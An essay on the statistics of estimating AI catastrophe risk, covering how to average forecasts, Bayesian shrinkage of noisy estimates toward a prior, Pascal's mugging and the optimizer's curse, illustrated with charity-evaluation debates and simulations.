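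The expected number of civilizations is 100 in both versions, but uncertainty about the factors lowers the median to about nine. The chance of an empty galaxy also changes, because it is not linear in the expected number. If the expected number given the true factors is N, the chance of finding none is about e⁻ᴺ. Raising N from 100 to 200 barely changes that chance, which is already almost zero, but lowering N from 100 to nearly zero raises it almost to one.

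The paper finds the same pattern with real estimates. Drawing each factor of the Drake equation at random from the values that scientists have published gives a mean of 53 million civilizations, but a median of only 100, and 30% of the results are below one. Finding no sign of other civilizations would therefore be only mildly surprising given the whole distribution, though it would astonish someone who looked only at the mean.

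Bates explains this with an example from the blogger Scott Alexander. God flips a coin and makes ten billion civilizations if it lands heads and none if it lands tails. The average is five billion, but there is a 50% chance of none, so nobody should be puzzled to see none.

For an AI catastrophe, the simulation's output is already the probability of a single event, so there is no later step where using the average could cause an error. If a fair coin determines whether the risk of catastrophe is 3% or 33%, the chance of catastrophe is 18%.

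### Pooling people and averaging hypotheses

The best defence of the 1.6% comes from forecasting, where the geometric mean of odds has a good record as a way to combine many people's forecasts of the same event into one number. Jaime Sevilla (2021), in *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts*, recommends it as the default because it beat both the arithmetic mean and the median in two large tests. One test covered about 1,300 forecasters and 69 questions about geopolitics. The other compared Brier scores (the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better) on roughly 850 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The geometric mean of odds scored 0.130 and the arithmetic mean 0.138.

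That advantage is modest. Giving more weight to recent forecasts lowered the arithmetic mean's score to 0.122, a larger improvement than the change of method. The Metaculus forecasts also ranged only from 1% to 99%, so they left out the very small probabilities where the two methods differ most.

Still, a plausible reason for the result is that people who know more tend to give more extreme answers. A reply to *Average probabilities, not log odds* (2021), an essay that argues for the arithmetic mean, included a simulation of this. Several experts watch the same situation develop, and each stops at a random moment. Those who stop later know more, and their forecasts are usually closer to 0% or 100%. Averaging log-odds gives extreme forecasts more influence, and it did better across a wide range of settings.

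One person's uncertainty between hypotheses has a different structure. If the 0.1% and 10% hypotheses each have a 50% chance of being the correct one, the probability of catastrophe is 5.05% by the ordinary rules of probability. The 0.1% is the probability of catastrophe if one hypothesis is true, and the 50% weight already covers how likely that is, so the 0.1% should not pull the estimate down further as a well-informed witness's report should. *Average probabilities, not log odds* makes the same point about experts when exactly one of them is right and nobody can tell which.

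The essay also shows that averaging log-odds can give probabilities that don't sum to 100%. Three experts consider three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the other two. Averaging their log-odds gives each outcome 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%. A commenter replied that one can scale the figures up to a third each. The author objected that the probability of the first outcome would then depend on whether anyone had asked about the other two.

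Neither average is right in general when people have separate evidence. In another of the essay's examples, two experts start at 50% on a claim, and each finds independent evidence against it that lowers their estimate to 25%. Someone who combines their evidence should go to 10%, below both forecasts. If both experts had started at 10% and independent evidence had raised each to 25%, the combined answer would be 50%. The right conclusion from the same two forecasts therefore depends on where the forecasters started and how much of their evidence they share.

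Two stories from the discussion of that essay make a similar point about outliers. In the first, nine people say that a lottery ticket has a 1 in 100 million chance of winning, and a tenth says 1 in 10. The arithmetic mean is about 1 in 100, but it would be foolish to buy tickets on that basis. In the second, the question is how likely you are to catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine people look at the length of the sequence and say 1 in 100 million. The tenth looks it up, finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and says 1 in 10. The estimates are the same in both stories, but in the second the tenth person's is the one to trust, because that person looked up the sequence.

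Sevilla usually recommends the geometric mean, but he recommends the arithmetic mean for models that rest on mutually exclusive assumptions. He made this exception when a reader asked how to combine estimates of extinction risk that came from fitting different curves to the same data and spanned many orders of magnitude. The reader preferred the median. Sevilla thought the mean was more appropriate because it showed that the possibility of a fat tail (a curve that makes very large disasters relatively likely) dominated the uncertainty, and that ruling out a fat tail should be the priority. He also suggested reporting both figures so that people could see how little resilience the estimate had.

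The right way to average several probabilities depends on where they came from. The geometric mean of odds is a reasonable default for combining the all-things-considered credences of people who have each seen part of the evidence, while the arithmetic mean is correct for combining the probabilities one person would assign under rival hypotheses. The better forecast, all things considered, is also the better number to multiply by the stakes, so the proposal some people make to forecast with the geometric mean and decide with the arithmetic mean can't be quite right.

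In a survey of AI researchers, the median probability of catastrophe was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. If the researchers disagree mostly because they hold rival views of how AI will develop, and an outsider cannot tell whose is right, the outsider's estimate should be closer to 16.2%. If they disagree mostly because some know more or have made fewer mistakes, a lower figure could be better. High answers strongly affect the arithmetic mean. If one respondent in ten says 90%, the mean is at least 9% whatever the other nine say. The geometric mean is even more sensitive to answers of 0%, since a single one makes the whole result 0%.

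The case for pooling people's forecasts doesn't support Bates's 1.6% either. The simulated forecasts aren't any person's forecasts, since each combines answers from as many as six respondents. The last row of Bates's survey table gives the respondents' own answers to the overall question, and the geometric mean of odds for those is 23.2%. If the forecasting evidence supports any figure, it supports that one. But the same statistic is only 2.3% when each respondent's own step-by-step answers are multiplied together. Either their direct answers were too high or their step-by-step answers were too low, and we can't tell which from the survey.

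### What the distribution is still good for

In the discussion of the essay, Bates conceded that there might be no principled reason to prefer the geometric mean, and said that the distribution was the more important result. Bates's example there shows what a distribution can add. You have bought a house in an area where faulty wiring causes fires, and you think yours has a 10% chance of catching fire each year. Then a builder tells you that an electrician named Smith did terrible work. Houses that Smith wired have a 50% chance of a fire each year, and the others have about a 1% chance.

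Your 10% can still be right if there is about an 18% chance that Smith wired your house. If you have to buy insurance tonight, 10% is the number to use. But you now also know, as you couldn't from the 10% alone, that it would be well worth finding out who did the wiring, because a Smith house needs rewiring at once and any other house needs almost nothing.

Bates wants funders to treat AI the same way. The essay recommends preparing one strategy for a high-risk world and another for a low-risk one, and spending much more on learning which we are in. In its simulations, the step that best separates worlds with a risk under 3% from those with a risk above 35% is whether AGI that has gained some power could go on to disempower humanity. Experts also differ most from the whole group on this step, with an estimate of 75.9% against 57.0%. Bates thinks we would very likely be in a low-risk world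 if people had about a 60% or better chance of containing such a system.

This advice holds only if the spread in the simulation reflects something research could discover, and the survey can't establish that. Suppose one respondent thinks survival depends on something as unpredictable as a coin toss in 2040. Another thinks AGI is equally likely to be easy to control, with a 99% chance of survival, or very hard to control, with a 1% chance. Both would write down 50%. Research could help the second respondent a great deal and the first not at all, but the simulation treats their answers identically. A wide spread of answers also doesn't show that any one respondent is unsure.

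About half of the simulated worlds have a risk under 3%, but these worlds are made by recombining survey answers, and concluding that our world has an even chance of being that safe requires a further inference. Bates did not give respondents a way to enter a range, and some said that a single number could not express what they thought. Asking each person how much their answer might change, and what they would have to learn to change it, would come closer to measuring the uncertainty that matters to a funder.

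## Shrinking a noisy estimate toward a prior

Readers should usually adjust a raw estimate, though not an all-things-considered credence, because they nearly always know something relevant that the raw estimate leaves out.

In a comment on a post by GiveWell (2011), Toby Ord, who co-wrote the Fermi paradox paper, gave the example of an IQ test. If someone scores 150, you should predict a lower score on their next test, even if the test is unbiased (each person's scores would average out to their true level over many sittings). If true levels follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, people at 140 are about 85 times as common as people at 160. A score of 150 is therefore far more likely to come from someone at 140 having a good day than from someone at 160 having a bad one. Low scores need the opposite correction, since someone who scores 70 will probably do better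 next time.

When the prior and the error both follow bell curves, the correction has an exact formula. Let the prior have mean m and variance a (the variance is the square of the standard deviation), and let the raw estimate x have error variance b. Then

adjusted estimate = (m/a + x/b) / (1/a + 1/b)

This is an average of the prior and the estimate, weighted by the inverse of their variances. If the IQ test's error has a standard deviation of 5 points, b is 25 and a is 225, so the score gets nine-tenths of the weight and 150 shrinks to 145. If the standard deviation is 15 points, the weights are equal and 150 shrinks to 125. The variance of the result is 1/(1/a + 1/b), which is smaller than either a or b.

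### Karnofsky's argument

Holden Karnofsky, a founder of GiveWell, applied this idea to charity in *Why We Can’t Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They’re Unbiased)*. One of his examples compares a new restaurant that has three online reviews averaging 5 stars with an older one that has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would expect the older one to be better. BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers from users' reviews, builds this judgment into its scores by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews of 3.66, the site's average. Under that rule, the new restaurant would score 3.97 and the older one 4.70.

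The site gives no formal reason for choosing ten imaginary reviews rather than one or a hundred. Karnofsky recalls that the site once used more, and that when it cut the number, little-known beers overtook mainstream ones at the top of the list.

Karnofsky criticized donors who multiply a series of guesses and treat the result as the expected value of a donation. He doesn't object to maximizing expected value, but he argues that these donors haven't calculated it, because they have left out what they already know about how much good donations tend to do. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for him.

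Suppose actions have an average value of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, in whatever units one likes. Someone claims that an action has value X, but the estimate is so rough that the true value could easily be 0 or 2X. Karnofsky represents this with an error whose standard deviation is X. The prior then has a weight of 1 and the estimate a weight of 1/X², so the adjusted value is

(X/X²) / (1 + 1/X²) = X/(X² + 1)

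A claim of 1 shrinks to 0.5, a claim of 10 to about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 to about 0.001. Above 1, larger claims shrink to smaller estimates.

Karnofsky offers this shrinkage as an answer to Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger threatens to harm a vast number of people by magic unless you hand over five dollars. Assuming the story is 99.99% likely to be false still leaves a value of 0.0001X, where X is the value of paying if the threat is real. The stranger can make that as large as they like by naming more victims. When X is one million, the flat discount leaves 100, while Karnofsky's formula leaves about a millionth.

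This is why he objects to donors who multiply a shaky estimate by 10% or 20% and consider the matter settled. The right adjustment depends on how noisy the estimate is, how strong the prior is and how far apart the two are. Another problem with applying a flat discount to catastrophe probabilities is that it always lowers them.

In GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, Karnofsky extended the argument to multiple estimates. If four independent estimates, each as rough as before, all give X, their combined error is half as large. The adjusted value then peaks at 1 instead of 0.5, when X is 2. This gain depends on the estimates being independent, though, and Karnofsky suspects that formal estimates of the same charity usually share data and assumptions. The same worry applies to AI, where even a thousand researchers' estimates of the risk aren't independent if they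 all come from reading the same few arguments.

### What makes large claims collapse

Karnofsky's result, that ever-larger claims end up worth almost nothing, depends on two assumptions. The prior must have thin tails, meaning that it gives extreme values almost no probability, and the error must grow about as fast as the claim. The table shows what happens when either assumption changes. Its heavy-tailed prior is a Cauchy distribution, which peaks at zero like Karnofsky's normal prior (a bell curve) but gives values above 10 a probability of about 3%, compared with less than 1 in 10²³ under the normal prior.

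| Claim X | Normal prior, error X | Normal prior, error 1 | Cauchy prior, error X | Cauchy prior, error 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 5.0 | 0.89 | 9.8 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 50 | 0.95 | 99.98 |

With a fixed error, the normal prior always halves the claim, while the Cauchy prior barely changes large claims. With a growing error, the Cauchy prior shrinks large claims heavily, but the adjusted value levels off just below 1 instead of falling to zero.

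Ord doubted that the error should grow as fast as Karnofsky assumed, and suggested X/2 or the square root of X. With an error of X/2, the adjusted value still eventually falls, but it peaks later, at X = 2. With an error of the square root of X, the adjusted value is X/(X + 1), which never falls. Karnofsky replied that for back-of-the-envelope estimates, the chance that the true value is zero or less should stay the same however large the claim is, which requires the error to grow in proportion to the claim. That is reasonable for numbers a stranger made up, but less so for a calculation in which most of the factors are well known and only one is a guess.

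The normal prior's thin tails drew more criticism. In a comment on GiveWell's follow-up post, the researcher Carl Shulman pointed out that vaccinating people in poor countries appears to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical lifesaving spending in rich ones. Under a normal prior, a charity has a one in tens of thousands chance of being more than four standard deviations above the mean, and a one in hundreds of billions chance of being more than seven above. Someone who really held such a prior could not believe, even with hindsight, that smallpox vaccination did far more good than the average donation, because they would always find a hoax or a mistake more likely.

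Shulman also derived an absurd conclusion from the prior, in what he called the Charity Doomsday Argument. If humanity survives to build a vast and lasting civilization, some cheap projects, such as tracking dangerous asteroids, will have done an immense amount of good. Under the prior, almost certainly no charity does that much good. It follows that humanity is almost certainly doomed or permanently stunted, and that one could work this out just by thinking about donations.

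Karnofsky agreed that nobody should use a normal prior for the number of lives saved. He defended a lognormal prior, which applies the same formula to the logarithm of that number. The lognormal handles vaccines better, though Shulman thought even its tails were too thin. It also measures error as a factor instead of an amount. If that factor is the same for every estimate, such as ten in either direction, large claims no longer shrink almost all the way back to the prior. With equal variances on the log scale, a claim of 10,000 times the typical value shrinks to 100 times, and a claim of a million times shrinks to 1,000.

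These adjusted values are medians, and the mean of a lognormal distribution is higher than its median. Guy Srinivasan, another commenter on the original post, pointed this out and redid the calculation in a spreadsheet. He found that very noisy measurements still seldom justified a high final estimate.

Steven Kaas wrote the fullest reply, *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (Kaas, 2013). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had an obvious interest in the answer, paid for it. Kaas accepts that Karnofsky's basic point doesn't depend on bell curves. In his example, a charity wants to invent "metawidgets", which have a 49.99% chance of being worth nothing, a 50% chance of being worth 1, and a 0.01% chance of being worth 100, for an expected value of 0.51. An analyst then reports that they are worth 100. This analyst finds the right answer half the time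 and otherwise picks one of the three values at random, so the report is four times as likely if 100 is correct as if it isn't. The report therefore raises the chance of the high value only to about 0.04%, and the expected value to 0.54.

Kaas disputes how much such estimates should shrink. Suppose the number of lives a charity saves per million dollars follows a heavy-tailed power law, in which one charity in 1,000 saves at least 1,000 lives and one in a million saves at least 100,000. The higher figure is 100 times as large and 1,000 times as rare, so evidence ten times as strong would make up the difference. Evidence of that strength is common. When you run into an acquaintance in a foreign city, the prior odds against its being that person may be billions to one, yet seeing their face is enough to convince you.

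Karnofsky's crucial condition is that the prior chance of an impact of at least X falls faster than X rises. If it does, he expects his broad conclusions to hold, even with a power law. The Cauchy prior is on the boundary, because an impact of at least 10X is about a tenth as likely as one of at least X. With heavier tails, the mugger can again raise the expected value of paying by naming more victims. Heavy tails can also cause difficulties in ordinary modelling. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* (2014) used medians because its extremely fat-tailed distributions produced unrealistically high means.

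Kaas cites another objection, from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. One of Karnofsky's charts combines a prior of 0 with an estimate of 10, each with a standard deviation of 1, to get 5. If both curves were right, an estimate that high would turn up less than once in a trillion tries, so anyone who sees one should suspect that the prior or the stated error is wrong. Likewise, someone who is nearly certain that the risk from AI is one in a million, and finds that a careful analysis gives 20%, has learned that the prior, the analysis or both are badly miscalibrated, and can't find out which by taking the midpoint.

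Some commenters objected to the bell curve for a different reason. They argued that an asteroid programme will almost certainly either do nothing or save the world, and is very unlikely to kill billions of people by mistake. Karnofsky answered that his curves describe uncertainty about an action's expected value, which can be wide even when only two outcomes are possible, because the chance of success may itself be a wild guess.

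### Shrinking a probability of catastrophe

The number of lives an action might save has no obvious limit, so a mugger can exaggerate it indefinitely, but a probability cannot exceed 100%. If someone puts the risk at 5%, the true figure can be at most 20 times as high.

To apply the formula to a probability, one can convert the probability to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which have no upper or lower limit. On this scale, 1% is −4.60, 10% is −2.20 and 30% is −0.85. The formula then estimates Howard's "definitive number", the number one would adopt as one's probability if one knew it.

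Suppose an argument yields a raw estimate of 10%, and the reader's prior is centred on 1%. If the estimate and the prior have equal variances, the adjusted log-odds are halfway between −2.20 and −4.60, or −3.40, which converts to 3.2%. If the prior is centred on 30% instead, the halfway point is −1.52, which converts to 17.9%. The table adds a more reliable estimate and a noisier one.

| Variance of the estimate's error | Prior centred on 1% | Prior centred on 10% | Prior centred on 30% |
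|---|---|---|---|
| One-third of the prior's variance | 5.8% | 10% | 13.5% |
| Equal to the prior's variance | 3.2% | 10% | 17.9% |
| Three times the prior's variance | 1.8% | 10% | 23.4% |

The estimate goes up if the prior is above it and down if the prior is below it, and noise affects only how far it moves. A person who says "this argument is shaky, so I'll act on a lower number" is therefore assuming a prior below the estimate, and should be willing to state that prior.

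Giving the prior and the noisy estimate equal weight on the log-odds scale is the same as taking the geometric mean of their odds. This method suits them because both are information about the same number, though it was the wrong way to average rival hypotheses. The result is still only the centre of a distribution, and a funder needs the mean probability.

Suppose the prior and the error each have a 90% range of a factor of ten in either direction, measured in odds. The adjusted distribution has a narrower range, about a factor of five in either direction, but its mean is still above its centre. The distribution centred on 3.2% has a mean of about 4.9%, and the one centred on 17.9% has a mean of about 21.8%. When the prior is also centred on 10%, the centre stays at 10% and the mean is about 13.3%. Shrinkage toward a slightly lower prior can therefore still produce a credence above the raw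 10%.

Before hearing the argument, the person with a prior centred on 1% had a mean of about 2.4%. That is below the funder's 3% threshold, so they would have bought vaccines. A noisy argument for 10% raises their credence to 4.9%, which is about half the argument's figure but double their earlier credence. They should now choose the grant.

### Where the prior comes from

BeerAdvocate can look up the average score of all its beers, but Karnofsky points out that charities have no such readily available average. The prior for a deworming charity could come from other deworming charities, health charities or charities in general, and nobody has good figures for any of these groups.

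The width of a prior matters as well as its centre. David Barry, another commenter on GiveWell's post, considered a published estimate that one kind of charity saves a life for $100, and assumed that this would put it in the best 5%. A typical charity would then spend about $4,500 per life if the middle 95% of charities span a factor of 10,000 in cost-effectiveness, but only about $260 if they span a factor of ten. Barry later realized that he had taken the $100 literally, when Karnofsky had argued for adjusting such estimates.

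The same difficulty with comparison groups arises for AI catastrophe. Someone who thinks of AI as the latest in a long line of technologies might start near 1%, while someone who compares it to the arrival of a more capable species might start near 30%. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that we cannot use the record to choose between such starting points. AI has caused no such catastrophe so far, which is compatible with a very wide range of probabilities, so the estimate depends heavily on the choice of prior.

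A very wide prior would leave the raw estimate almost unchanged. Karnofsky thinks adopting one is a mistake when people know more than they can write down. Even a vague sense of how such claims usually turn out can matter if the estimate is vague too. He would rather state an intuition openly than use a formula that leaves out most of what he knows. He acknowledges that people who do this can mistake what they want to believe for a prior.

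### Counting the same doubt twice

The formula assumes that the estimate does not already include the prior, but often it does. Kaas quotes another commenter, Oscar Cunningham, who pointed out that people who produce estimates have usually used their own priors, so a reader should adjust only for the difference between those priors and the reader's own. If the estimator and the reader share a prior, and the estimator has applied it properly, the reader has nothing to adjust.

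The author who started with a raw 10% and a prior centred on 1% published 3.2%. If a reader with the same prior notices that the argument is weak, treats the 3.2% as raw and moves it halfway to 1% again, the result is 1.8%, the same as if the argument were three times as noisy as it is. Double counting can also raise an estimate. With the same raw 10% but a prior centred on 30%, the author publishes 17.9% and the reader raises it to 23.4%.

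A funder can also make this mistake alone. They might shrink the probability of catastrophe because the argument for it is weak, use the result to estimate how many lives a grant would save, and then shrink that estimate too because it looks high compared with other grants. The second adjustment is justified if it reflects separate doubts, such as whether the safeguard would work, but the weakness of the argument should count only once.

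One reply to Cunningham was that authors may use their priors badly or spend too little time on them. Kaas adds that an author may have applied only part of a prior. Someone who drops a line of reasoning because its conclusion seems too good to be true has already applied part of the discount, perhaps without noticing.

In charity evaluation, published figures are often raw. Ord told Karnofsky that Giving What We Can, the organization he had helped to found, quoted unadjusted numbers because it had not computed any others, and because other people could then apply their own priors. Karnofsky had read many cost-effectiveness estimates and had never seen one with a formal adjustment of this kind. Probabilities of AI catastrophe are more mixed, but a few questions to the author can help to tell which kind a figure is:

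- Did the number come straight out of a calculation, or did you change it after seeing it?
- Would you bet at these odds? An author who publishes 10% but would bet only at 3% has published a raw estimate.
- What would you have said before you did this work, and how much does that still count in the figure?
- If your argument turns out to be wrong, how likely is a catastrophe anyway? An author who has never considered this has probably given the output of the argument alone.
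- Did you leave out any step or scenario because it made the result look too high or too low?
- If you worked on this for another month, where would the figure end up on average? If the answer is not the present figure, it is unfinished.
- Is it a mean or a median?

The answers may conflict, as the direct and step-by-step answers in Bates's survey did. When they do, or when the author can't say, it may be better to set the published figure aside and look at the evidence behind it. Kaas recalls older advice to share likelihood ratios instead of final beliefs. For example, an author might say that a test result is four times as likely if AI systems will be hard to control as it is if they will be easy to control. Readers who start at 1% and at 30% can both use that ratio without adopting the author's prior. But as Kaas concedes, this is often impractical when there are many hypotheses to compare,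 and authors don't always know how they arrived at their figures.

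## Choosing the largest of several noisy estimates

Funders usually compare estimates for several causes and fund the one that looks best. The estimate for the chosen cause then tends to be too high, even if every estimate was unbiased. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006).

In their simplest example, three options are all truly worth 0. An analyst estimates each one separately, with errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the chooser takes the option with the highest estimate, so on average the chooser expects 0.85 and gets 0. The lowest estimate averages −0.85 and the middle one 0, so the errors cancel across all three, but the chooser acts only on the highest.

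The result also holds when the options differ in value, and the proof takes three steps:

1. Call the truly best option B. The highest estimate can't be lower than B's estimate, because B is one of the options in the comparison.
2. B's estimate is right on average, so the highest estimate is on average at least B's true value.
3. Whatever the chooser ends up with is worth no more than B. On average, then, the winning estimate is at least as high as the true value of the winner, and it is strictly higher if errors sometimes put another option ahead of B.

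The proof does not require bell curves or independent errors, but the size of the effect depends on such details. The effect shrinks as the true values move apart, because errors then change the ranking less often. Smith and Winkler also simulated this, but a fault in their model made most of the published figures too low. For example, with a gap of 1 between the options, they reported an average disappointment of 0.22 instead of the correct 0.54. The table uses the numbers from their 2007 correction.

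| Gap between true values | Average disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

Gelman (2026) stresses in *The optimizer's curse* that when the chosen option disappoints, the problem is an over-optimistic forecast, not a bad decision. If all the estimates are equally noisy, the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet.

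That changes when some estimates are noisier than others. If the three options are again worth 0 but the third has errors three times as large, the third has the highest estimate 43% of the time, against 29% for each of the others. Its estimate averages 2.65 when it is the highest, compared with 0.71 for either of the others when they are. The extra noise makes the third option more likely to be chosen and more overestimated when it is, so people who rank options by their raw estimates will favour the ones they understand least.

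### Simulated charities

In 2026 the blogger titotal simulated a charity evaluator choosing among 30 projects. The projects' true effects had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars, and the evaluator's errors had a standard deviation of 50. Over 10,000 runs, the evaluator typically overstated the top-ranked project's effect by about 50 lives per million dollars, or roughly a quarter of its true value. The top-ranked project was the best one slightly more than half the time.

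titotal then made 15 of the projects speculative. These were no better or worse on average than the 15 "grounded" ones, but the evaluator's errors about them had a standard deviation of 200. A speculative project came top 93% of the time, usually wrongly. An evaluator who ignored the speculative projects and funded the best-looking grounded one saved nearly twice as many lives as one who funded the overall winner.

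The evaluator fixed this with shrinkage, multiplying grounded estimates by 0.8 and speculative ones by 0.2. The usual formula gives these weights for these errors and a prior mean of zero. Grounded projects then won about 90% of the time, and overestimates of the winner were no more common than underestimates. But the weights depend on the spread of true effects as well as on the noise. If speculative projects' true effects had also varied four times as much as grounded projects' did, the formula would have given both types the same weight.

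A follow-up post changed the assumptions in six ways, starting from a version in which all 30 projects had errors of 200.

- **Pessimism.** To cancel the overstatement, the evaluator had to mark every project down by about 350 lives, although the best project saved only about 200. Ordinary caution would have been far too little.
- **Better research.** Cutting the errors from 200 to 50 raised the true value of the winner from 85 lives per million dollars to 181. With $100 million to give away, it would have been worth spending up to $53 million on that research.
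- **Mixed noise.** When the errors ranged evenly from 1 to 200, the winner typically looked worth 321 lives and was worth 111.
- **Shape.** Skewing the true effects toward high values made little difference. Giving them very long tails nearly removed the overstatement, because the best project was then so far ahead that errors seldom hid it.
- **Spreading the money.** Funding the top few projects instead of the top one reduced the overstatement but usually saved fewer lives. It helped when one project was secretly ten times as uncertain as the rest.
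- **Shared errors.** The more the errors had in common, the smaller the overstatement. If every estimate was off by the same amount, the ranking was exactly right.

As in the debate over Karnofsky's prior, long tails in the true values make a very high estimate more believable. How far to trust such an estimate depends on whether the true values or the errors have the longer tail, and for AI nobody has a record that would settle this.

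### When a higher estimate is weaker evidence

In titotal's simulations, the evaluator knew which projects were speculative. Often a reader can judge an estimate's reliability only from how extreme it looks. Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu modelled this situation in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability* (2012). People's results in the model depended on both skill and luck, including luck that builds on itself, as when an early success makes the next one easier. The most successful people were not the most skilled on average. *A normative theory of luck* explains that exceptional success tends to come from exceptional circumstances, where early luck can overwhelm merit.

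titotal's numbers produce something similar if half the projects are speculative and nobody labels them. An estimate of 100 lives then implies about 56 real ones, and an estimate of 200 implies about 85. Beyond that, higher estimates stop helping: 300 implies about 81, and 400 about 84. A higher estimate suggests a better project, but it also suggests a speculative one, and the two effects roughly cancel. If the speculative errors were twice as large again, an estimate of 300 would imply only 43 lives, compared with 79 for an estimate of 200.

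Some evidence outside simulations fits this pattern. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* describes a study of 49,000 Swedish men who had taken a cognitive test for military service. Scores rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off and dipped slightly at the very top. The test measured only one kind of ability, though, so the highest earners may have had other strengths.

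Repeated selection doesn't necessarily help. *When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) simulated 50 firms, half of them skilled on average. A firm's performance was its skill (1 or 0) plus a single draw of luck that it kept for life. In each period, the worst tenth of firms closed and new ones replaced them. When luck followed a bell curve, the share of skilled firms kept rising. When luck followed a Cauchy distribution, which has long tails, the share rose at first and then fell back to nearly half. With Cauchy luck, a firm with a performance of 2 has a 71% chance of being skilled, but one with a performance of 10 has only a 55% chance, because a score of 10 takes enormous luck with or without skill.

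The decline disappeared when firms got a new random draw of luck every period. Likewise, an alarming estimate of AI risk that has survived years of discussion deserves extra trust if people have worked it out again from different starting points, but much less if they have mostly repeated the original calculation, because they will have repeated any mistakes in it too.

### Ranking AI, nuclear and pandemic risks

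A funder is choosing among grants against an AI catastrophe, a nuclear war and a pandemic. Each grant has the same stakes and effect as the earlier AI grant, so the funder picks the one against the risk with the highest estimate. The funder doesn't know that unlimited study would put all three risks at 2%, below the 3% at which a grant becomes a better buy than the vaccines.

Suppose 90% of nuclear and pandemic estimates fall within a factor of 2.3 of the right figure, measured in odds, while 90% of AI estimates fall within a factor of 12. The AI errors are then three times as large on the log-odds scale, as in the example with the noisy third option. The AI estimate will be the highest 43% of the time, typically at about 7%, and the funder will then choose the AI grant over the vaccines. When the nuclear or pandemic estimate is the highest, it is typically about 2.8%, just too low for the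 funder to choose that grant over the vaccines.

This selection effect is a reason to lower a fragile estimate only for someone who came to focus on AI by comparing raw estimates of different risks. That includes someone who chose to work on AI years ago because its risk looked larger than others, even if they have made no comparisons since. An engineer who was hired to assess AI risk, and would have reported the answer whatever it was, doesn't have this reason to lower their estimate.

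A funder who has already shrunk each estimate properly shouldn't cut the AI figure further for every rival it beat. In titotal's first simulation, an estimate of 250 lives becomes 200 whether the project beat one rival or 29, because errors in the other projects' estimates give no information about this one. With more rivals, the winner's raw estimate will usually be higher, so the same weight removes more lives from it.

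Selection can also make a risk estimate too low. Suppose an AI developer estimates the danger of three versions of a system and releases the one that looks safest. If the three are equally dangerous and the estimates equally noisy, the released version's estimate will on average be 0.85 standard deviations too low. Like the funder, the developer is optimizing, but for safety, so correcting the estimate raises the probability of catastrophe. A commenter on Gelman's post recalled the same problem in bidding for contracts, where the lowest bidder has very likely underestimated the cost and may lose money.

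### Picking one published estimate of a single risk

When estimates concern different risks, the largest one is at least some evidence of a larger risk. If they all concern the same risk, only one figure is right, and the estimates differ only because of their errors and what each estimator happened to know. The table row with a gap of 0 shows this second case.

Suppose three teams independently estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, the right figure is 5%, and each team's error has a standard deviation of 1 on the log-odds scale. The highest estimate will typically be about 11% and the lowest about 2.2%. A campaigner who quotes the highest will exaggerate the risk, and a company that quotes the lowest will understate it by a similar factor. A reader who sees all three estimates can avoid both mistakes by combining them.

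Often a reader sees only one estimate. If they know that a company commissioned three such assessments and published the lowest, and they have no other evidence, they should add 0.85 to the published estimate's log-odds, which takes 2.2% back up to 5%. If the company published the lowest of ten, they should add 1.54. The number of estimates matters here, unlike in the funder's case, because the unpublished ones were about the same risk and were all higher.

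Why a reader chose an estimate matters more than where it ranks among the others. If they pick the most careful of three assessments and it happens to be the lowest, they have no selection effect to correct for. But many people choose a figure partly because they like it, and published estimates of AI risk vary enough to suit almost anyone. Someone who settles on 1% because it lets them stop worrying should raise their estimate, and someone who settles on 50% because it makes their work feel urgent should likewise lower theirs.

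### Correcting without good data

Smith and Winkler propose shrinking each estimate toward a prior and ranking the options by the results, called posterior means. They call this "disciplined skepticism". If the prior and the error sizes are right, the winner's posterior mean is neither too high nor too low on average, however many options are compared. Luke Muehlhauser, in *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* (2011), called the solution "rather straightforward".

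Chris Smith, who had been responsible for GiveWell's main cost-effectiveness analyses, disagreed in *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), an essay on the website Coverage Critic. He accepts that the remedy may work very well for an organization with long records of its predictions and their outcomes. Most philanthropists have no such records, and some causes are so new that nobody could have collected any. He describes trying to estimate the probability of whole-brain emulation (copying a mind into a computer) within his lifetime. His first thought is 1 in 10,000, his second is 1 in 100, and he compromises on 1 in 1,000. Smith calls such figures "hazy probabilities" and thinks a prior made from them only makes guesswork look methodical.

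Smith also finds it odd that Karnofsky relies on an intuitive prior but avoids the formal calculation. He argues that anyone who can draw their prior can do the calculation, so perhaps these intuitions aren't priors. He advises favouring projects that look good under several models, funding work that will test the models, learning more about the subject, and preparing society for problems that nobody can predict.

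Defenders of the Bayesian approach replied that it already separates hazy probabilities from firm ones, because evidence moves the hazy ones further. They also asked which parts of Smith's advice apply to choosing the best of many projects but not to assessing one picked at random. Using several models and learning more would help with both. That seems right, and it suggests that Smith's objection is mostly about weak evidence in general. But selection does make extra checking more valuable, as titotal's $53 million example shows, and the top-ranked estimate needs it most.

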